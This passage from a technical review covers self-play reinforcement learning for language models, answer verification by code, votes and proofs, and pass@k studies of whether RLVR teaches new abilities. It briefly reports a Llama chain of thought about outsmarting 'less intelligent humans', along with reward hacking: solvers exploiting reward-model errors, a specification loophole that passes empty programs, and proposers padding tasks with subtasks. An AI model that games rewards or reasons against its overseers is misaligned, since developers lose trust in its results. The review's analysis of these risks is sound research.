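The rate also means different things in the two columns. In Absolute Zero it is the share of answers that are correct, whereas in R-Zero it is only the share that agree with each other.

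Zhao and colleagues say their reward favours tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for the hardest tasks that the solver ever solves. Chance makes the effect less extreme. If the solver's true success rate is 1%, it will usually fail every attempt, and the proposer will earn nothing. With n attempts and a true success rate of p, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

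With eight attempts, this is highest at a success rate of about 26%, and at 1% it is only 0.07. With 64 attempts, it is highest at a success rate of about 6%, so the number of attempts affects how hard the problems become.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule for arithmetic and algebra. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 otherwise, so an agreement rate of 0.7 would earn the full reward.

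All these rewards depend on the current solver, so the problems can get harder as it improves. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information. As its solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which encourages it to write questions that need more steps. But difficulty alone doesn't make a question useful. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* points out that R-Zero's formula measures how uncertain the solver is, not whether a question would teach the solver to use tools.

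Training the proposer has brought modest gains. When Zhao and colleagues only prompted the proposer instead of training it, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier tasks from its prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, never updating the proposer lowered scores by 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the subject, and some of these differences were hardly larger than the variation between runs. At this scale, varied problems seem to matter at least as much as the exact reward formula.

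### Checking answers by running code

Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on standard programming and mathematics problems, giving the two subjects equal weight in the average. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a base model specialised in programming, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which had used 57,000 of them. Larger versions of the Qwen coder model gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from reinforcement learning on human-written problems.

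All the training tasks were about code, yet the 7-billion-parameter coder model improved from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and gained only 5.0 points in programming. Part of the mathematics gain probably came from teaching a base model to answer questions properly, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been through its developer's ordinary post-training, already scored 37.0. The general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.8 overall after Absolute Zero training, and the Instruct model averaged 46.7. On these tests, self-play did about as well as ordinary post-training without using any human-written tasks.

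Running the code verifies only the final answer, not the chain of thought that led to it. In one chain of thought, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training still needs human oversight, even if people no longer write the tasks.

### Checking answers by vote

For many questions, no program can compute the answer, so R-Zero samples several answers from the solver and treats the most common one as correct. Huang and colleagues report that this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 points on tests of general reasoning. They also report that, after three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on the general tests and OctoThinker-3B gained 3.65.

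Chen and colleagues give the proposer only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and have the solver answer each problem four times. This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format raised accuracy to 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. Better formatting could therefore account for more than two thirds of the improvement on linear equations, but less than a quarter on multiplication. The results are also somewhat inflated because they use the best test score from each run of 100 steps.

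For programming, Chen and colleagues have the proposer write five unit tests with each problem, and the solver's reward is the fraction of tests it passes. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on a set of competition problems. The tests don't depend on a vote, but the proposer can still write a test with the wrong expected output.

A vote doesn't work well for open-ended requests, because good answers to "write a letter of complaint" won't match word for word. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba et al., 2025) uses a reward model instead. One model acts as both proposer and solver, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's response scores badly. An additional quality score discourages the proposer from writing nonsensical requests. This training made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct better at following instructions. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside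 the proposer and the solver. Both methods bring back the risk that the solver learns to exploit errors in the neural network that scores its responses.

### Checking answers by proof

Formal proofs are more reliable than unit tests, which cover only a few inputs. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do for every permitted input. The solver writes the program in Rust, along with a proof that it meets the specification. A tool called Verus checks the proof, and if the proof passes, the program is correct for all permitted inputs.

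The guarantee covers only what the specification states. If a specification for sorting requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Wilf and colleagues filter out invalid specifications, but this doesn't ensure that the remaining ones describe useful programs.

Wilf and colleagues don't reward their proposer. They show it problems labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible, according to how often the current solver succeeds, and ask for a new one at a chosen level. They train the solver much as in STaR, by fine-tuning it on its own verified solutions. They chose fine-tuning over GRPO because Verus sometimes rejects a correct program. GRPO would make the solver less likely to write that program again, whereas fine-tuning only leaves it out of the training data.

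Training started with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems, so the method still uses human data. After training, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct solved 25.3% of the problems in a separate set, MBPP-Verified, on the first attempt. It solved 11.0% after the same kind of training without newly proposed problems. On a second set, HumanEval-Verified, it solved 16.2% with newly proposed problems and 11.0% without them.

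Wilf and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 9.6 times in a different experiment, where the loop started with the MBPP-Verified questions but not their solutions. The model reached 36.8%, compared with 3.8% when it trained only on the original questions. An earlier method that used prompting alone reached 6.5%, so the factor of 9.6 is large partly because the baseline was weak.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also starts from the problem it is trying to solve. For a very hard theorem, it generates many variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on them, using the proof checker Lean to verify its proofs. The model may get no reward on the original theorem for a long time, but it can prove some of the variants and use what it learns to get closer to proving the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems,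 including the hardest, after people had translated the problems into Lean's language.

### Rewarding parts of long tasks

Mathematics and programming problems can be written in full before anyone attempts them. In a simulated home or a set of apps, the proposer may need to explore before it can propose feasible tasks, and the solver may fail a long task after doing most of it correctly. Explorer-Zero (October 2026) addresses both difficulties.

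Its proposer first explores the environment, then announces a task and carries it out. Suppose it finds an apple, heats it and puts it on the dining table. It can mark each of these steps as a subtask, and the system saves the state of the environment each time it does. The final state is the stored answer. Because the proposer has reached that state, the task must be possible.

The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the written task. It earns 1 if it reaches the saved final state. Otherwise it earns the share of subtasks it completed, so heating the apple but leaving it in the microwave earns 2/3. This helps GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Suppose failed attempts complete none, one or two of the subtasks with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The chance that eight failed attempts all earn the same reward is

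0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.4%

With a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole task, it would be 100%.

The proposer's reward for difficulty works like R-Zero's but uses the real success rate, measured against the saved state, instead of agreement. The proposer also gets more reward for using varied actions and for each subtask it marks. That could encourage it to add pointless steps, so Liu and colleagues reject tasks with redundant subtasks. In AppWorld, they found that rewarding subtasks increased the share of the proposer's actions that contributed to the final task.

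They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters for ALFWorld, a text-based household, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. For AppWorld they also trained one with 30 billion. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved:

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B | ScienceWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
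| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Liu and colleagues adapted R-Zero to these environments by treating the most common final state as the correct one. Self-Challenging uses a fixed proposer that writes a checking program with each task. Explorer-Zero did better than both, but training on human-written tasks alone did better than Explorer-Zero. Combining the two gave the best results, though some of the advantage may come from the 200 additional training steps this included.

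In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero scored 45.8% without subtasks, and adding them raised the score by almost 14 points. But subtasks changed both the problems and the solver's rewards, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The saved state also doesn't guarantee that the written task is accurate. If the proposer describes something slightly different from what it did, a solver that follows the description will fail.

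### Where self-play goes wrong

When the solver's answers are checked by a vote among them, the vote can pick a wrong one. Chen and colleagues print an example without comment. The proposer's problem is 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.69. The solver rounds 3.69 down to 3 partway through and answers 235. If most of its attempts do the same, the vote marks 235 as correct, and training penalises any attempt that gets 235.69.

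Suppose the solver gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake. With nine attempts, the majority vote is right 73% of the time if p is 60%, but only 27% if p is 40%. Training on the majority answer therefore tends to strengthen whichever answer is already ahead. The proposer doesn't prevent this, because R-Zero's formula gives a reward of 0.8 to a question on which 60% of answers agree, whether the majority is right or wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct such errors without outside guidance.

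*Beyond Uncertainty* adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. Disagreement can reveal a mistake that one version makes confidently, but this helps less if all the versions have learned the same mistake.

The problems can also become too similar, because training makes the proposer write more of the kinds of question that earn a high reward. R-Zero deducts reward for questions that repeat each other's wording within a batch, but the proposer can still repeat a question in a later batch or ask for the same reasoning in different words. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) compares later methods, including one that trains a detector to recognise questions like those the solver has already trained on and rewards the proposer for avoiding them.

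Prompting a model to write varied problems isn't enough. Chen and colleagues told a model to write 6,400 arithmetic problems of widely varying difficulty before training began. These problems were noticeably less varied than those from a proposer that kept learning during training, and the solver learned less from them.

A small amount of human data can guide both the proposer and the solver. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that unguided self-play often levels off quickly or even makes the model worse. Their method, R-Few, shows the proposer a few human-written examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of suitable difficulty. The examples steer the proposer towards subjects that people care about, and the human answers provide some rewards that don't depend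 on the solver's own judgement of what is correct. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 3.0 points higher in mathematics when trained with R-Few than with R-Zero. It roughly matched General-Reasoner, a model trained on 20 times as much human data.

### The gap between judging and generating

Self-play without outside help relies on the idea that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a way to measure this, called the generation–verification gap. A model answers many questions and then judges its own answers. The gap is the accuracy of the answers the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers.

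Suppose 40 out of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all answers, a gap of 24 points. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however good its answers were.

The model then trains on the answers it accepted. If it learns to reproduce them to within an error of ε, then

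gap − ε ≤ improvement ≤ gap + ε

In the example, one round can raise accuracy from 40% to about 64%. Another round adds little. If the judge is consistent and the model has learned perfectly from the first round, the judge would now remove none of the model's answers, even though about 36% are still wrong.

Song and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the models' own judgements of answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The models became more likely to get a question right in a few attempts, but less likely to get it right in many attempts. They had apparently stopped giving some rare but correct answers.

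The size of the gap depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one point, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles but had a gap of 17 points. Smaller Qwen2 models had almost no gap on these puzzles, although checking a completed sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers. Choosing a task with easily checked answers is therefore not enough, because the model also has to be able to check them.

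The bound assumes that the model learns only to imitate the answers it accepted. Song and colleagues acknowledge that practice on easy problems could also improve its reasoning on harder ones, which would take it past the bound, but in their experiments the only extra improvement came from better formatting. Those experiments used fixed sets of questions. A proposer can supply new ones and delay the plateau, but new questions don't make the model better at judging its answers.

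Voting has a similar limit. It helps as long as the solver's most common answer is more accurate than a single attempt, and it gives no signal once all attempts agree.

### What an outside check changes

A perfect external verifier would accept all 40 right answers in the example and none of the wrong ones, so the gap would be 60 points instead of 24. More importantly, the verifier would not inherit the model's mistakes, so it could keep correcting them in later rounds. The output of a Python program doesn't depend on what the solver predicted, and Verus applies the same checks however confident the solver is.

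Training can still level off. To keep improving, the solver has to succeed occasionally, and the proposer has to keep finding problems the solver can learn from. In Absolute Zero, Python checked every answer, but after about 200 steps the 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving on tasks like those it trained on. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models continued to improve.

Self-play is much easier in board games. AlphaZero became stronger than any human at Go by playing against itself. The rules determined the winner of every game, so the result was correct even when both copies of the program played badly. Wilf and colleagues contrast this with language, where the number of possible outputs is vast and the available verifiers are often weak.

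Games also remove much of the need for a proposer. An opponent of equal strength is always challenging and improves at the same rate as the player. The goal also stays the same, so a program that wins more games of Go is getting better at what its developers wanted. A proposer for a language model has to choose from an unlimited range of tasks, and it may end up producing puzzles that a computer can check perfectly but nobody needs solved. R-Few reduces this risk by using human examples, and AlphaProof largely avoids it by generating variants of a theorem that people have asked it to prove.

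## Does this training teach new abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises the share of problems that a model solves on the first attempt. The model may have learned to do something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to do occasionally. Researchers test which is true by giving the trained model and its base model hundreds of attempts at each problem and comparing how many problems each model solves at least once.

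### Ten problems, a hundred attempts

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three. If the attempts are independent, the average pass@k over N problems is

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

where pᵢ is the model's success rate on problem i. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, found that this formula matches measured curves very closely. For the ten problems it gives:

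| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model solves more problems with 24 or more. Extra attempts barely help the trained model, because it solves seven problems within a few tries and never solves the rest. In this example, training concentrated the model's probability on solutions the base model could already produce, and left it unable to solve three problems the base model could solve. If training had instead taught the model to solve problems the base model couldn't, the trained model could have stayed ahead at any number of attempts.

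In practice, the trained model is still more useful. Pass@k at large k measures whether a model can reach the right answer in, say, a hundred attempts. To benefit from those attempts, a user needs some way to pick out the right one, and most questions don't come with a verifier.

### The base model catches up

Much of the dispute goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models (Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) to versions trained with RLVR. Most of these versions came from one project, which used GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only correct answers. The tests ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with images.

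As in the ten-problem example, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a collection of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Two models with more elaborate training, including one from the DAPO project, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models at one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

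After training, Qwen2.5-7B had more Minerva problems that it solved almost every time and fewer that it solved 10% or 20% of the time, but also more that it never solved. Song and colleagues had seen a similar loss of rare correct answers when models trained on their own judgements. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

Loss of variety explains part of this gap. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's outputs as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Using 32 rollouts per training question instead of 8 also helped only a little.

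The researchers also checked whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. For each of two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on 16 of the trained model's solutions. (Perplexity is e raised to the average error per token.) The values were about as low as for solutions the base model tends to write. This is fairly weak evidence, because it covers only two problems and because an average can hide a rare but decisive token. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity rises by less than 1%, but the base model will almost never write that solution.

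Distillation had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. A student model can learn from a teacher's solution that it would never have found itself, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own attempts.

Even if RLVR only makes models more reliable, it still has plenty of room to improve them. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. With all of them, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. This gap differed by only 1.3 points between the best and worst algorithms.

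### What pass@k can't show

No number of failed attempts proves that a model can't solve a problem. If it fails 128 times, its true success rate is probably below about 2.3%, and if it fails 256 times, below about 1.2%. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the base models succeeded within a number of attempts that is practical today.

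Lucky guesses are a bigger problem at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on the AIME. The trained model had one for 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' success on these problems, although the AIME sample is tiny. The base models also caught up with the trained ones in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

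Wen, Liu and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists this work among the more optimistic studies, because RLVR improved correct reasoning when the measure took reasoning into account. The two measures can give very different results. If a base model solves a problem soundly in 0.1% of attempts and guesses the answer in another 1%, its ordinary pass@256 is 94% but its strict pass@256 is 23%. The stricter measure requires a person or model to judge thousands of chains of reasoning, and those judgements can be wrong.

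Some gains in pass@1 don't reflect better reasoning. In experiments from 2025, random rewards improved the mathematics scores of some Qwen models. Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are right, so the training must have brought out something the models could already do. Clipping lets the probabilities of common tokens rise more than those of rare ones, so even random rewards may strengthen a model's usual way of solving problems, which raises its score if that way works well.

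Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the pretraining data. Public mathematics problems appear online with their answers, and training could make a model better at recalling an answer instead of working it out. Contamination would also raise a base model's pass@k, because a partly memorized answer may appear once in a few hundred attempts.

Results from Qwen models on public mathematics tests therefore need support from other models or other tests. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, repeated their experiments with a Llama model partly for this reason. Wang and colleagues generated problems from algebraic systems they had invented. Yue and colleagues found their pattern in both Qwen and Llama models, and in programming as well as mathematics, so contamination alone is unlikely to explain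 it.

### Training for longer

The models that fell behind may simply not have trained for long enough. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that training first narrows what a model can do and may later widen it. They calculate how an update is expected to change a token's logit, the number from which the model computes the token's probability. When the advantages average out to zero, their formula simplifies to

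expected change = η × π × A

where η is the step size, π is the token's current probability and A is its advantage. An option that the model rarely chooses therefore gets only a small push, however good it is.

Suppose a model can begin a solution with one of three methods. The table gives invented success rates for each method and the resulting push, π × A, early and late in training. Here the advantage, A, is the method's success rate minus the average.

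| Method | Success rate | Chosen early | Push early | Chosen late | Push late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | +0.117 | 98% | +0.002 |
| B | 10% | 59% | −0.123 | 1% | −0.005 |
| C | 90% | 1% | +0.006 | 1% | +0.003 |

Early on, the push towards A is about 20 times as strong as the push towards C, although C is the better method. Meanwhile B almost disappears, which is a loss if B is the only method that works on some other problem. Pass@k at large k can fall during this phase. Once the model nearly always chooses A, the average success rate is close to A's rate, so A has almost no advantage left. The push towards C is now stronger, and the model can start to switch.

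The switch can happen only if the model still produces C occasionally. If C appears in 1% of rollouts, about 15% of groups of 16 contain it, but at 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. The analysis covers one token at a time and leaves out clipping, so it shows that the model can recover, but not that it usually does in long training runs.

Yao and colleagues also suggest training only on the rollouts that score below average, so that the model loses less variety. Making a wrong choice less likely spreads the probability it loses over all the alternatives, whereas rewarding a correct choice takes probability away from the other correct ones. In their experiments, this kept most of the base model's variety and gave competitive scores.

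Researchers at NVIDIA tested longer training with a method called ProRL. According to Yao and colleagues, they argued that earlier studies had stopped before new abilities could develop, and that prolonged training reaches solutions the starting model doesn't. A related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes a prolonged training run that used about 16,000 GPU-hours on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The training pool held 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When scores dropped or stopped improving, the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained and restarted the optimiser, which often led to further improvement.

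In *Scaling Up RL*, pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in the wrong tags. The model often made no meaningful progress on the harder kinds of puzzle, which the paper attributes to missing basic skills or background knowledge. The paper compares the models on only one attempt per problem, so its results can't show whether the trained model solves problems that the starting model never would. The starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it may have had abilities that its own pretraining didn't give it.

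Longer training also reaches a limit. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. With 16 rollouts per question, the average mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.08, then slipped to 62.02. With 512 rollouts per question, 32 times as many, the score reached 62.85 after 134 steps, a gain of only slightly more than one point. Larger groups are more likely to include rare solutions. A solution that the model finds in 0.1% of attempts turns up in 40% of groups of 512, but in fewer than 2% of groups of 16.

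### Reliable steps make long tasks possible

Wang and colleagues argue that making existing skills more reliable can itself create a new ability, because success rates multiply over the steps of a task, as in Huang and colleagues' implicit curriculum. In a five-step task, raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% raises that of the whole task from 0.24% to 16.8%.

To test the idea, they trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps on 12,800 single operations from four systems, then gave the models problems that chain two to five operations. One of the systems works like a simplified Enigma machine. Each state has three letters, with A to Z standing for 0 to 25, and the model adds two states letter by letter, starting again at A after Z. For example, adding A, C, Z and B, B, C gives B, D, B.

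Before training, the models failed some of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and averaged about 60% success on that 22.6%. A rise from below roughly 2% to about 60% is much too large to be luck. Success on a whole problem also correlated strongly with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

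Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. A base model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 99% chance in 2,000. The same training can therefore look like a new ability when the test allows 128 attempts, but like better reliability when it allows 2,000.

The contrast with Yue and colleagues' results may also come from the choice of problems. A base model can often solve nearly every problem on familiar mathematics tests within a few hundred attempts, so training can add few solved problems and could lose some. On long problems in an unfamiliar system, the base model's success rate starts near zero, and improving the individual steps raises it for any number of attempts, k.

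Even in this experiment, training made the Llama and Gemma models less accurate on some operations they had already mastered, while Qwen lost much less accuracy. Training maximizes the average reward, so an update can make a model worse at a few problems if it gains more on others.

### How much depends on the base model

A reward for the final answer doesn't always teach a model the right steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out a condition for when it does. They treat a solution as a series of choices among skills that the model already has. For each choice they define a task-advantage ratio:

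ratio = P(correct answer, if the model uses this skill here) / P(correct answer, if it doesn't)

Training makes the choice more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

A model can answer a yes-or-no question by guessing, which is right 50% of the time, or by working it out. A weak base model that starts the calculation but usually gets lost may be right only 40% of the time. Starting the calculation then succeeds 0.8 times as often as guessing, so training teaches the model to guess. If a stronger base model finishes the calculation correctly 80% of the time, calculating succeeds 1.6 times as often as guessing, and the same training, with the same question and verifier, teaches it to calculate.

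Barzilai and colleagues prove that, if the correct choices have a clear advantage, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. This holds for problems where a partly correct solution is already more likely to pass than a wrong one. Without that advantage, learning can take exponentially long, or the model can settle on a worse method. The proof explains how RLVR can teach a model to combine skills, but it assumes that the skills themselves never change, so it can't show whether RLVR creates new ones.

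In a controlled experiment published in December 2025, Zhang, Neubig and Yue reached a similar conclusion. They found real gains only when the training problems were near the edge of what the model could already do. On much easier problems, the model can only become more reliable, and on much harder ones, every rollout fails, so there is nothing to reinforce. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies. Studies that use mostly problems the base model can already solve will tend to find that RLVR only improves reliability, while those that use problems at the edge of its ability are more likely to find new abilities.

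### Problems the model never solves

Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO gets no signal from the problems a model could learn the most from. Researchers deal with this by temporarily making such problems easier to solve.

One way is to give the model part of the solution as a hint. In reverse curriculum reinforcement learning, an earlier method that Cai and colleagues mention, the model starts from a late point in a solution and has to finish it. If the model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, a group of 16 full attempts has a 4% chance of including a correct solution. If the model receives the first three steps, the chance rises to 78%. As the model gets better at the ending, training can move the starting point back towards the beginning.

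Developers can also split the task into parts and train the model on each part, as Wang and colleagues did with single operations. If the model succeeds at each step 30% of the time, about 6% of groups of eight attempts at a single step give no signal, compared with 98% for the full five-step task. But developers need to know the steps and be able to check each one, which is easy for an invented algebra and much harder for a research problem.

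Agashe and colleagues began training with two solved problems of the same kind in half the prompts. This share fell steadily to zero, so by the end the model had to work without examples. They prepared only 20 solved problems for each puzzle task, with reasoning written by GPT-5.2. The table shows success rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved less than 5% of the problems in each task before training. RLOO is another reinforcement learning algorithm, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group.

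| Task | GRPO | GRPO with examples | RLOO | RLOO with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 53.3 | 75.7 | 20.3 | 67.3 |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 48.0 | 60.7 | 23.0 | 66.0 |
| Spelling words backwards | 51.0 | 52.7 | 63.7 | 89.7 |
| Finding rules in number sequences | 26.0 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Transforming matrices | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

The examples improved performance on every task with GRPO but reduced it on two tasks with RLOO. Agashe and colleagues think the benefit depends on how well the chosen examples match the structure of the task.

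The method was also tested on Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. Q evaluates expressions from right to left, so 2*3+4 gives 14 instead of 10. A 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data included Q code solved none of the test problems at first, and only 0.4% with examples in the prompt. After ordinary GRPO, it wrote valid Q 89.1% of the time but solved only 5.0% of the problems. With worked examples during training, it wrote valid Q 80.9% of the time and solved 26.3% of the problems. Ordinary GRPO mostly taught the model to write code that runs, even though the reward gave partial credit for each test passed.

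Cai and colleagues claim to have trained models to do more than their base models can. Their method first gives the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the original model learns from the solutions by supervised fine-tuning. The improved model then trains with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The cycle runs three times.

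Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Two of the tests are AIME papers with only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The third, MATH500, has 500 problems and gives a steadier picture:

| Model | Base, pass@256 | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum method |
|---|---|---|---|
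| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

Ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 for three of the five models here, so the decline that Yue and colleagues found isn't universal. But Llama's score fell by 18 points. Across all three tests, the curriculum method solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, and failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

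These results don't show that reinforcement learning alone enables a model to solve problems its base model can't. The teacher's solutions bring in outside knowledge, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation expanded what models could solve. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the base model and ordinary RLVR, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone, so it is unclear how much each stage contributed.

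Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The DeepSeek model in the table had learned from a much stronger reasoning model, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH500 at the first attempt. Something in the test setup, such as a limit on response length, may have held it back, in which case part of the gain could come from learning to answer within that setup. The pass@1 results after training are hard to use because Cai and colleagues give two different figures for the same model and test (63.9% and 46.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500). Their pass@256 figures don't have this discrepancy.

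### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Many training runs were short, with 100 steps in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 500 in Agashe and colleagues' puzzle experiments. R1-Zero's run had 10,400 steps, and frontier developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake its base model, and suggest that tasks with many turns of interaction might also make a difference.

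Frontier models almost certainly also need to solve a problem occasionally before they can learn from it, because this requirement follows from how the update works, whatever the model's size. A larger model will occasionally solve harder problems, but there will still be some it never solves. The finding that base models solve more problems than their trained versions when both get many attempts is less likely to carry over unchanged. Frontier developers train on a much wider range of tasks, can keep adding problems at the edge of the model's ability, and mix reinforcement learning with fine-tuning and distillation. Their finished models can therefore gain abilities from several sources, and a comparison with the base model wouldn't show which stage was responsible.

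Outside researchers can't make that comparison for closed models because they have no access to the base models. A thousand attempts at each problem would also be very expensive for long tasks, where a single attempt can take more than an hour.

The difference between reliability and ability also matters less on such tasks. The median software engineering attempt at Microsoft AI takes 249 turns. If every turn has to succeed, a model that gets 97% of turns right completes a task of that length about once in 2,000 attempts, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it 78% of the time. The actual difference is smaller because real agents can often recover from a mistake. This case would still fit Pachocki's view that reinforcement learning elicits what pretraining made possible, since the weaker model could in principle do the task, but a company that wanted its software fixed would have had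 no use for that model before the training.

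## What additional training compute buys

More reinforcement learning usually raises a model's success rate, but eventually each doubling of compute adds less than the one before. Khatri and colleagues measured this relationship for mathematics problems and found an S-shaped curve regular enough to predict the second half of a training run from the first.

### The S-shaped curve

The formula gives the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, after C GPU-hours of training:

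R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

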